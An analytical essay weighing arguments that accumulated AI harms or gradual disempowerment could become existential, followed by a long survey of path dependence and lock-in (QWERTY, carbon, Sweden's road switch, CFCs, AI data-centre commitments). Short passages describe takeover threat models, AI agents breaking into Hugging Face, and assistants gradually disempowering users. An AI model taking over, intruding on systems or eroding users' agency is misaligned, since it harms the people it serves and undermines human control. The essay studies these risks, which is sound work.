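Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. People who see no way of joining the elite may try to overthrow it, with support from others who feel left behind. The resulting instability would make it harder for a government to act.

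Responding to one harm also leaves less capacity to respond to the next. British hospitals had little to spare at the worst moments of the Covid pandemic. A long series of disasters can also leave people too tired or defeatist to use the resources they still have.

Elites may do nothing because they don't feel the damage. A public hospital's failure matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.

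Finally, disinformation and rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is, let alone what to do about it.

An invented example shows how large such an effect could be. Cyberattacks do 10 units of damage to a country every year, and by the end of each year the country repairs half of all the damage outstanding. The unrepaired damage levels off at 10 units. Then a wave of disinformation, which destroys nothing itself, makes people argue so much about what to fix that the country repairs only a quarter of the outstanding damage each year. The unrepaired damage now levels off at 30 units, although the attacks are no worse than before.

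Bales gives three endpoints that could make the combined harm existential. In the first, extreme power concentration, a few states, companies or people gain control and use AI to keep it. In the second, systemic control loss, competition pushes every powerful group to hand its decisions to AI systems. These systems then pursue narrow interests or easily measured targets such as GDP, and no group can stop using them alone without losing ground to the others. The third is a deliberate AI takeover, which would be easier in a society that had already given AI systems a lot of power and could no longer agree on what was dangerous. None of these is the general collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, although Bales adds in a note that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

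He argues that all this is plausible but does not claim that it is probable. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will. He also sets aside most of AI's benefits to examine the worst cases. This is a sensible way to decide what to study, but the paper is not evidence that a polycrisis is likely.

### Losing influence while everything works

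People could lose control of their societies without a crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests tolerably well, but not automatically. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

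In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they produce what workers want because workers spend those wages. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology that ruins its followers usually declines along with them.

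If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, each of these reasons weakens. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that does the same falls behind its rivals. An attempt to protect people in one system can leave them more exposed in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, its citizens come to depend on the state for money when the state no longer depends on them.

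Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. GDP rises, crime falls, elections go ahead, and the important decisions happen elsewhere. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The researchers count even the relative version as an enormous loss of human potential, since humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends of its own choosing. By Greaves's test, it would be an existential catastrophe only if that comfortable but powerless future were worth less than half, or less than a tenth, of what people could otherwise have expected, depending on where one puts the threshold. (This takes the value of immediate extinction as zero.)

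Recovering from a collapse means restoring lost production and services. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a trigger or an outage, so there may be nothing to restart. It resembles lock-in more than a cascade, because people can't reverse it once they have lost the means to do so. A country that restores its power grid within a day of a blackout is therefore showing resilience, but its citizens may still have lost their say in how it runs.

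### Do the harms add up?

Bales's first premise is the easiest to accept. Several harms on his list already occur. When he wrote in February 2025, he could still call AI's cyber capabilities rudimentary, but AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face. The premise requires only that the harms exist, though, and some of them may be small. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. His example of a damaging cyberattack is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a large loss but one that a health service can survive.

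The second premise is harder to defend because interactions can also reduce harm. As Bales acknowledges, a dramatic AI accident might prompt careful regulation that prevents other harms. AI could also strengthen a state's capacity to act or improve its defences against cyberattacks. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that, for individual users, a later response can correct an earlier mistake or weaken a harmful pattern. Bales expects the damaging interactions to dominate in scenarios where things go badly wrong, but that is close to true by definition and doesn't establish how often such scenarios would occur.

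Weakened institutions don't necessarily reach a threshold, even when the damaging interactions dominate. In the invented country, slower repairs tripled the unrepaired damage, but it levelled off because the country repaired more each year as damage grew. Suppose instead that its repair crews can fix at most 12 units a year. They can keep up with the 10 units of damage that attacks cause each year. If disinformation lowers their limit to 11, they still keep up and nobody notices a difference. If it lowers the limit to 9, the unrepaired damage grows by one unit a year indefinitely, unless the country hires more crews. An accumulative catastrophe requires a fixed or shrinking limit on repairs and a government that doesn't or can't raise it.

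Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments might fail to build up their capacity for prevention for ordinary reasons. Each visible crisis draws money and experts away from prevention, the experts leave, and eventually the institution no longer knows how to plan ahead. Below some level of capacity, he thinks, recovery becomes infeasible because rebuilding would always compete with the next emergency. His simulations reach that level in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with some of the standard ones. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real institutions. The mechanism is believable, and many public bodies have probably been through a mild version of it, but some have rebuilt their expertise after a scandal or a change of government.

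The third premise requires more than severe damage. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid became a global emergency. The example supports her claim about how far a crisis can spread, but not her claim that recovery might be impossible, since economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic. Listing harms doesn't establish whether people could rebuild after something much worse.

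Bales's endpoints partly avoid this difficulty, because a dictatorship or an AI-run economy can ruin humanity's prospects without a collapse. Either would still have to last, which depends on whether anyone could make it permanent. His second and third premises are also in some tension. The harms he describes interact by weakening governments, while a totalitarian endpoint requires an unusually strong one. Bales answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or first weaken a state and then help whoever seizes it. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument.

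On balance, the case for accumulation is strongest as an argument about vulnerability. Smaller harms could plausibly cause society to badly mishandle a crisis it would otherwise have survived. But they would cause an existential catastrophe only if they led to a lasting loss of control or a collapse with no recovery, and the fact that harms accumulate is little evidence that either would happen.

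### Who would lose power, and would they let it happen?

A different objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people would still own the machines. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, the end of wages would not leave everyone poor, because income would go to the people who own capital, and they could use AI to invest it. The leaders of the main states and AI companies could also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement.

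On this view, the process would most likely end with very few people holding power, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they did not pursue what people wanted from them. The notes' explicit guess is that an outcome where all humans are disempowered despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues' paper offers a partial answer, citing the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Owners also rely on a state to enforce their property rights, and it is uncertain whether that state would still serve people. But the landowners lost power to other people, not to machines, so the example is better evidence that a particular elite can be displaced than that everyone can.

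The objection mostly changes which catastrophe to expect. If a few hundred people permanently held all the power and used it badly, most of humanity would still have lost its influence. The notes are more reassuring about timing, because a gradual process gives people years to study it, and they could use AI to help. But this helps only if people recognise what is happening while they can still act on it.

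Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be as passive as they are in Kasirzadeh's scenario and the account by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in both accounts feedback loops only ever make matters worse, and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did.

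Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong social protection and stricter AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States regulates lightly. AI would therefore spread at different speeds and provoke different reactions, which would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

His own proposal is the "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of superhuman AI, whether or not it exists yet, causes enough upheaval to change how people develop or govern it. He compares this to a bank run, in which a bank fails because its customers believe it will. With AI, the expectation could have the opposite effect, because people who expect to lose control may act to prevent it.

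Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a direct reply by early December 2026, but their papers already address some of Jedlička's criticism. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions the negative feedback that contains a problem until it crosses a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the process and still fail to stop it, and say that it is currently possible to intervene. Jedlička's claim that they consider only reinforcing feedback is therefore too strong, though he is right that both papers discuss what speeds the process up much more than what could check it.

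The machine-breakers are an awkward example for Jedlička, because the machines spread anyway, and he concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that leverage. If they are right, resistance is much more likely to succeed early than late.

Unrest also plays opposite roles in the two arguments. For Jedlička it can interrupt a dangerous trend, while for Bales it is one way society loses its capacity to respond. Either could happen, presumably depending on whether institutions can still turn anger into reform. Jedlička expects that some conflicts could be violent, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anything interrupted them. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the path would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect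 a good outcome. He says he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic way of building scenarios, so the critique provides no probabilities.

### Measuring the capacity to respond

Some of these disagreements concern things governments could measure. The simplest sign of a society's capacity to respond is how quickly it recovers from shocks of similar size. If repairs in the invented country remove half of the remaining damage each year, 12.5% of the damage from a single shock is left after three years, compared with 42% if they remove a quarter each year. A real government could compare how long hospitals take to restore normal service after successive cyberattacks of similar severity.

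Backlogs are another sign. If court delays and lists of unpatched computers keep growing between crises, institutions already lack the capacity that ordinary conditions require. The staff and money still available at the worst point of a crisis would show how close institutions came to their limit. To see whether accidents lead to better rules, regulators could record how long they take to act after a serious AI failure and whether the same failure happens again. Improvement on all of these measures would count against the polycrisis argument, and a steady decline would support it. Neither would show exactly where a threshold lies, and Kasirzadeh treats early-warning signals as an open research question.

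Human influence needs its own measures, because a state run by AI might recover from blackouts faster than any government does today and still ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. But *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many such proposals don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost influence over their work, or may be getting more done.

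The same problem arises with individual conversations. Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer looks fine to a reviewer, but the user may gradually lose the ability to see any other side. If the user becomes isolated, their use of the assistant could be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. An average across all users could hide harm to a few. Li and colleagues recommend studying how outcomes change over repeated use, with suitable comparisons, instead of scoring single answers.

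Some early evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns* (2026), which reports that potentially disempowering conversations with its AI are becoming more common. Users tend to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seem to have acted on what the AI told them, so satisfaction scores would be a bad way to detect the problem. The accompanying paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), adds that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, and describes the loss of influence in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and structural. Nobody has yet shown that disempowering conversations lead to that kind of loss.

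Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend two measurements in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The first is the human share, over time, of decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a decision. The second is whether an organisation could return decisions to people if it had to, which requires people who still have the necessary knowledge. The second is fairly easy to test. A hospital that relies on an AI service to schedule its beds could switch the service off for one quiet day every three months and have its staff do the work. If they take longer each time, the hospital is losing its ability to manage without the service, even if its contract lets it leave at any time.

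## Path dependence and lock-in of technologies and institutions

A hospital whose staff can no longer schedule beds by hand will probably keep its AI service even if its contract allows it to leave. Economists have studied this kind of persistence since the 1980s, mostly in older technologies such as typewriters and cars. Political scientists have since applied the same ideas to constitutions and pension schemes.

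An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, so that a different early event could have led to a different outcome. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the next draw has a two-in-three chance of being red. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the mix by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the mix stabilises. The final mix depends mostly on the early draws, so a hundred urns filled this way would probably end up with a hundred different mixes.

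Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, but many things last for other reasons. A Roman bridge may still stand because stone is durable, but its age doesn't make anyone more likely to build another like it. People still use soap because it works and nobody has offered anything much better. High switching costs alone do not make an outcome path dependent either. A port on a coast's only natural harbour would be very expensive to move, but almost any sequence of events would have put it there.

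Some social scientists call a process path dependent whenever earlier events affect later ones. Pierson finds this too loose and reserves the term for processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. The usual cause is increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can turn a small early lead into lock-in. A simple version of the model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, might go as follows.

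Suppose that delivery firms in about 1900 are replacing their horses with vans. Half are city firms, which prefer electric vans, and half are country firms, which prefer petrol. For each firm, getting the type it prefers is worth 5. Each van already on the road adds 0.5 to the value of buying another of the same type, because designs improve and more mechanics know how to repair them. Firms buy one at a time as their horses die, in an order that nobody controls. If d is the number of electric vans minus the number of petrol vans, the advantage of buying electric is

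5 + 0.5d for a city firm, and −5 + 0.5d for a country firm.

While neither type leads by more than 10, every firm buys the type it naturally prefers, assuming that a firm that would benefit equally from either does the same. The lead then goes up or down by one with each purchase, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once electric vans lead by 11, a country firm gains 0.5 by buying electric, so country firms switch. Their purchases increase the lead, so no later firm has a reason to buy petrol.

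Reaching this point takes 121 purchases on average. Each purchase changes the lead d to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability. The average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by 1 per purchase on average, and the contest ends when it reaches 11², or 121. Half of contests end within about 90 purchases, but about 6% take more than 300.

The winner depends on the order in which the horses die, which is a matter of chance, so someone who knew only every firm's costs and preferences couldn't predict it. The odds are even at the start. When electric vans lead by d, their probability of winning is (11 + d)/22, so a lead of five vans raises it to 73%. Preferences also affect the odds. If the country firms' preference for petrol were worth only 2.5, they would switch at a lead of 6, and electric vans would win about 65% of the time.

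Reversing the outcome costs more with every purchase. Just after lock-in, a subsidy slightly above 0.5 would be enough to make a country firm buy petrol again. A hundred purchases later, the lead is 111 and the subsidy would have to exceed 50.

Without increasing returns, the effects of early accidents fade. If existing vans had no effect on the value of new ones, each type would end up with about half the market. The same would happen if each van made its type less attractive, say by using up scarce fuel, because firms would then switch to the less common type.

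The model leaves out several things that could prevent lock-in. Its firms don't wait for better vans or try to guess which type will win, and no manufacturer cuts its prices to catch up. But foresight can also make lock-in more likely, since a buyer who expects one type to win has a good reason to choose it now. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that both technologies can share the market if the gains from further adoption eventually run out.

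### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years improving a typewriter whose typebars tended to clash and jam. He began with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them by trial and error. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacturing, and its mechanics made the last changes, which put every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

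QWERTY had only a small lead at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon avoided jamming altogether, and some had a main row, DHIATENSOR, whose letters could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation is that typewriters and typists formed a single system. A machine was worth little to an office without someone who could touch-type on it. The more QWERTY machines offices owned, the more reason typists had to learn QWERTY, and the more typists knew QWERTY, the more reason offices had to buy QWERTY machines. Typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

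The economist Paul David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised too early and "on the wrong system". His main evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented in the 1930s. According to wartime experiments by the US Navy, faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining a group of typists within ten days of full-time work.

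The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They summarised their case for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason.

The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their speed rose by 75%. A second group of 18 typists received extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the report on the experiment compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, while for the QWERTY group it compared the averages of the first four and last four tests. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also didn't explain how the Navy chose either group. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported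 that Dvorak himself had conducted the experiment.

Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The groups were small, but other studies also found modest differences at best. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. With that gain, someone who types for four hours a day would need about four years of working days to save as much time as the training took.

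Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that QWERTY won by luck. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and machines with other layouts won some of them. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not use QWERTY.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and computer searches to test claims about QWERTY's origins, and sided with David and Arthur. On the other side, Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for laboratory markets that got stuck with an inferior product, and found none. This is useful evidence that markets don't get stuck easily, but a laboratory can't reproduce decades of training and investment.

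The claim that QWERTY, which most of the world uses, is much worse than the alternatives has not held up. David's account of how a standard forms has held up better, because it doesn't depend on QWERTY being bad. Offices and typists had good reasons to settle on one layout, and once they had, a slightly better one was unlikely to replace it. Today anyone can change a computer's layout in its settings, so typists no longer depend on what offices buy. QWERTY now persists mostly because people are used to it and would gain little by switching.

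### Was the mistake avoidable?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as would happen if the health ministry's stopgap contract provided a service as good as any alternative. In the second, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option that they could feasibly have chosen, then or later, but did not choose it.

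They accept that the first two are common. Only the third conflicts with standard economics, and they think it requires very unusual conditions. They discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. That person chooses A, and so does everyone who follows. But B's benefit grows more with each new user, so if every user's benefit depends on the final number of users, B is better once there are more than thirty.

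Liebowitz and Margolis ask what these adopters know. If they know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, the mistake is second-degree. The mistake is third-degree only if someone knows that B is better but can't profit from that knowledge by, for example, buying the rights to B and subsidising its first users.

The contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats supports their case. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Customers apparently cared more about recording time than about which format had come first.

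This argument works best when a technology has an owner who gains if it spreads. It works less well for conventions nobody owns, such as which side of the road to drive on, and for products that harm people other than their customers. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a change, so they don't regard staying put as inefficient when millions of people would be better off switching but coordinating the switch is too expensive. That may be sound economics, but those people are still locked in to the worse option.

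### Why political institutions lock in more readily

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, partly because most political goals require collective action. A firm with a better product can win customers one at a time, but someone who prefers a small new party gains little by being the first to vote for it. Political institutions are also dense, meaning that laws and agencies build on one another and apply even to people who would rather opt out, as a tax code does.

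People can also use power to gain more of it. A party that wins an election may redraw the electoral districts to help it win the next one. Finally, politics is complex and opaque. A firm can tell from falling sales that something is wrong, but it can take ten years to find out whether a school reform worked, and people will still disagree about why.

People also adapt to the rules they live under. The economist Douglass North observed that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates (Pierson's account, quoted in Sunlight Foundation, *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)*, 2008). Those people then have a reason to defend the rules. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) adds that an organisation's codes and channels of communication resemble durable machinery. Staff spend years learning them, and much of that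 knowledge is useless elsewhere.

Path dependence can block a reform that many people want. For example, in a pay-as-you-go state pension scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government switched to having workers save for their own retirement, one generation would have to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. The longer the scheme runs, the more people have planned around its promises.

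Some institutions are hard to change by design. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. This difficulty protects the rules from whoever is in power, and most people probably want at least some rules protected this way.

Pierson gives good reasons to expect institutions to last, but does not estimate how often they fail to change. New governments repeal old laws, and revolutions replace constitutions. A state can also order everyone to change at the same time, which a firm trying to win customers one by one cannot do.

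### Carbon lock-in

Technologies and institutions can also lock each other in. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that this has happened with fossil fuels, and calls the interlocked technologies and institutions a techno-institutional complex. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed the least promising replacement for the horse, because it was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electric power. But petrol was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and chance also helped. Steam cars lost a place to refill with water when horse troughs were closed, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race helped persuade the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better.

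Governments built roads for the growing number of drivers, and the roads made cars more useful. In the United States, federal fuel taxes have gone into a highway fund since 1956, so more driving has paid for more roads. People bought houses they could reach only by car, and as voters they wanted cheap fuel. In Arthur's model, a large enough subsidy can always revive the losing technology, but Unruh argues that the government that would have to pay the subsidy helps to keep the winning technology in place.

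Unruh's evidence includes many energy-saving measures that people have not adopted, even though the measures would apparently pay for themselves. A British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to use about 20% less energy for the same economic output. After industry and households had made those savings, a 1990 study found another 20%. Some economists reply that such measures must have hidden costs, or people would already have adopted them. The second 20% could also reflect ten years of ordinary technical progress. So the studies suggest that something was holding back adoption, but they don't show how much lock-in contributed.

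In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues consider fossil fuels especially prone to entrenchment because the equipment is expensive and lasts a long time. Unruh nevertheless describes carbon lock-in as persistent, not permanent, and argues in a 2002 paper that escaping it may take forces from outside the system.

Later events have partly supported his view. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, after subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a market and Chinese factories expanded to supply it. Almost nine in ten new cars sold in Norway in 2024 were electric, largely because the state had taxed petrol cars heavily for years and exempted electric ones. Increasing returns can therefore also help a challenging technology, if someone pays for the early stages when it is still behind.

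### Sweden changes sides

Driving on one side of the road is a nearly pure case of increasing returns. Arthur's 1983 paper describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Small payments to individual drivers would then be useless, because they wouldn't outweigh the danger of driving into oncoming traffic.

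Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, as in right-driving countries, which made overtaking dangerous. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament voted in 1963 to switch to the right anyway and allowed four years to prepare.

Crews moved or replaced about 360,000 road signs, bus companies had to buy or convert vehicles so that the doors opened on the new kerb side, and several cities scrapped their trams. Early on Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities cleared most traffic from the roads. At 4:50 a.m. the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed carefully to the right and waited, and at 5 a.m. they drove on. Accidents fell at first, probably because people were more careful, and returned to their usual level within about two years.

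No single Swedish driver could have switched to the right-hand side of the road alone, but parliament could switch everyone at once through an expensive public works project. How hard an outcome is to leave therefore depends on who is trying to leave it. The change was also easier because Swedish cars already suited driving on the right, and the new rule joined Sweden to a larger network of countries that did the same. Britain, which has no land border with a country that drives on the right, considered the same change in the late 1960s and rejected it.

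### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safer coolant for refrigerators, which had often used toxic or flammable gases. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, in foam and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, adopting CFCs was a second-degree mistake, because nobody choosing a coolant in 1930 could have known about the damage.

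By the 1980s, factories and equipment were designed for CFCs, and technicians were trained to work with them. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required developed countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and other countries to do so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls.

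The Montreal Protocol had increasing returns. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so each country that joined left a smaller market for the rest. A fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The substitutes also let people keep their refrigerators and habits much as they were. Leaving fossil fuels is harder because it means replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems, and many owners of fossil fuels have nothing comparable to sell instead.

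Many of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so although people reversed the choice to use them within a generation, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition until about the 2060s.

### What made exit possible

Sweden's parliament could decide for every driver in the country, but nobody had that authority over the world's use of CFCs, so the treaty had to make joining more attractive than staying out.

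Changing an entrenched standard doesn't always require legal authority. *Path Dependence*, an EH.net overview, points out that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Railways in the southern United States had long used a wider gauge than those in the north. Over two days in 1886, after months of preparation, southern crews moved one rail inwards by about three inches on some 11,500 miles of track. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view that private owners can coordinate when there are few enough of them and each stands to gain.

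Escaping lock-in also required a workable alternative and time to prepare for it. Swedish crews prepared new signs and road layouts before the country switched to driving on the right, and the Montreal Protocol set deadlines years ahead and tightened them as substitutes improved. None of these changes required every user to want it. Most Swedish voters had opposed the switch, and few refrigerator owners had an opinion about coolants.

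These reversals succeeded, so they can't show how often attempts fail, but they show that increasing returns and high switching costs are not enough to make an outcome permanent.

### Four conditions for lock-in

A claim of lock-in first requires that several outcomes were once possible. One way to check this is to compare places that started in similar circumstances. Countries with the same cars and the same kind of roads still ended up driving on different sides, so history must have influenced the outcome. If every country had independently chosen the same side, that side would more likely have been the better choice.

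The chosen outcome must also reinforce itself, meaning that an identifiable process, such as training, compatible equipment or a growing group of people who profit from it, makes the alternatives less attractive over time. Popularity or age alone isn't enough. If the reinforcing process stops, the outcome may last a while out of habit, but challengers no longer fall further behind.

Lock-in requires that exit be costly or blocked. The benefits of switching can justify the cost, as they did in Sweden. A blocked exit is more serious, because no benefit is large enough if nobody has the authority to make the change, or if those who have it would lose power by using it. A switching cost that looks prohibitive for one hospital may be manageable for a government acting for all hospitals.

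Finally, the outcome must withstand the shocks it is likely to meet, so any claim of lock-in needs a time span. An arrangement with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting a century is about 90%. The health ministry's contract clearly meets the other three conditions. The ministry once had two rival suppliers and a plan for its own system, and each year of training, record-keeping and legislation has made leaving more expensive. But fourteen routine renewals are weak evidence that the arrangement could survive a tripled price or a week-long outage.

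## How reversible AI investments, suppliers and rules are today

The health ministry's contract became hard to leave over thirty years. Most AI contracts and laws are less than five years old, so nobody knows which would survive a serious shock. There is more evidence on the other three conditions for lock-in, and it differs a lot between chips and buildings, suppliers, and rules.

### Thirty-year leases and six-year chips

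Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mainly on AI data centres and the equipment and energy they need. About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet's commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year.

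Some of these contractual commitments are more binding than others. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, examined the company filings behind an earlier, smaller total. That total included orders that buyers cannot cancel and contracts that make them pay whether or not they take delivery. It also included contracts that buyers can cancel for a fee and payments due only when a supplier delivers. Getting out of the commitments would therefore cost less than the full $3 trillion, but outsiders can't tell how much less.

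Suppose a company leases a data centre for 30 years at $100 million a year. After five years it no longer wants the building, and the best tenant it can find will pay $60 million a year. The company loses $40 million a year for the remaining 25 years, or $1 billion. If it had changed its mind after 15 years, it would have lost $600 million. Unlike the winning technology in Arthur's model, a lease gets cheaper to leave every year, unless the company renews it or signs more. So a large commitment can create a high switching cost without the self-reinforcing process that lock-in requires.

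The chips inside the buildings have much shorter lives, though estimates differ. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that cloud companies have retired older designs only after seven to nine years, and not because the chips had stopped working. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found that the five most recent designs to drop out of use for training the largest models did so a median of 3.9 years after release.

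Much of the disagreement is about what counts as useful, because a chip stops being good enough for the largest models long before it stops being worth running. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for Nvidia's A100 chip in 2020. It now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, by Zeoli's figures, but costs only about $0.40 an hour to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) cited weak rental prices as a sign of low demand for older chips, but prices have since partly recovered. One-year contracts for the H100, the A100's successor, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

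An owner who regrets buying an A100 still gains by running it while the rent is above 40 cents, because the purchase price is already spent. If demand for AI fell sharply, some owners might go bankrupt, but their creditors would probably sell the chips to someone who would keep using them. An investor can therefore get out of AI computing more easily than a society can reduce how much of it there is.

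Today's chips will soon provide only a small part of total AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total grows at the same rate, the chips that exist now will make up 40% of it in a year (1/2.5), 16% in two years and about 6% in three, even if they all stay in use. Most of the chips that will be running in 2029 haven't been made yet, so their buyers could still choose differently.

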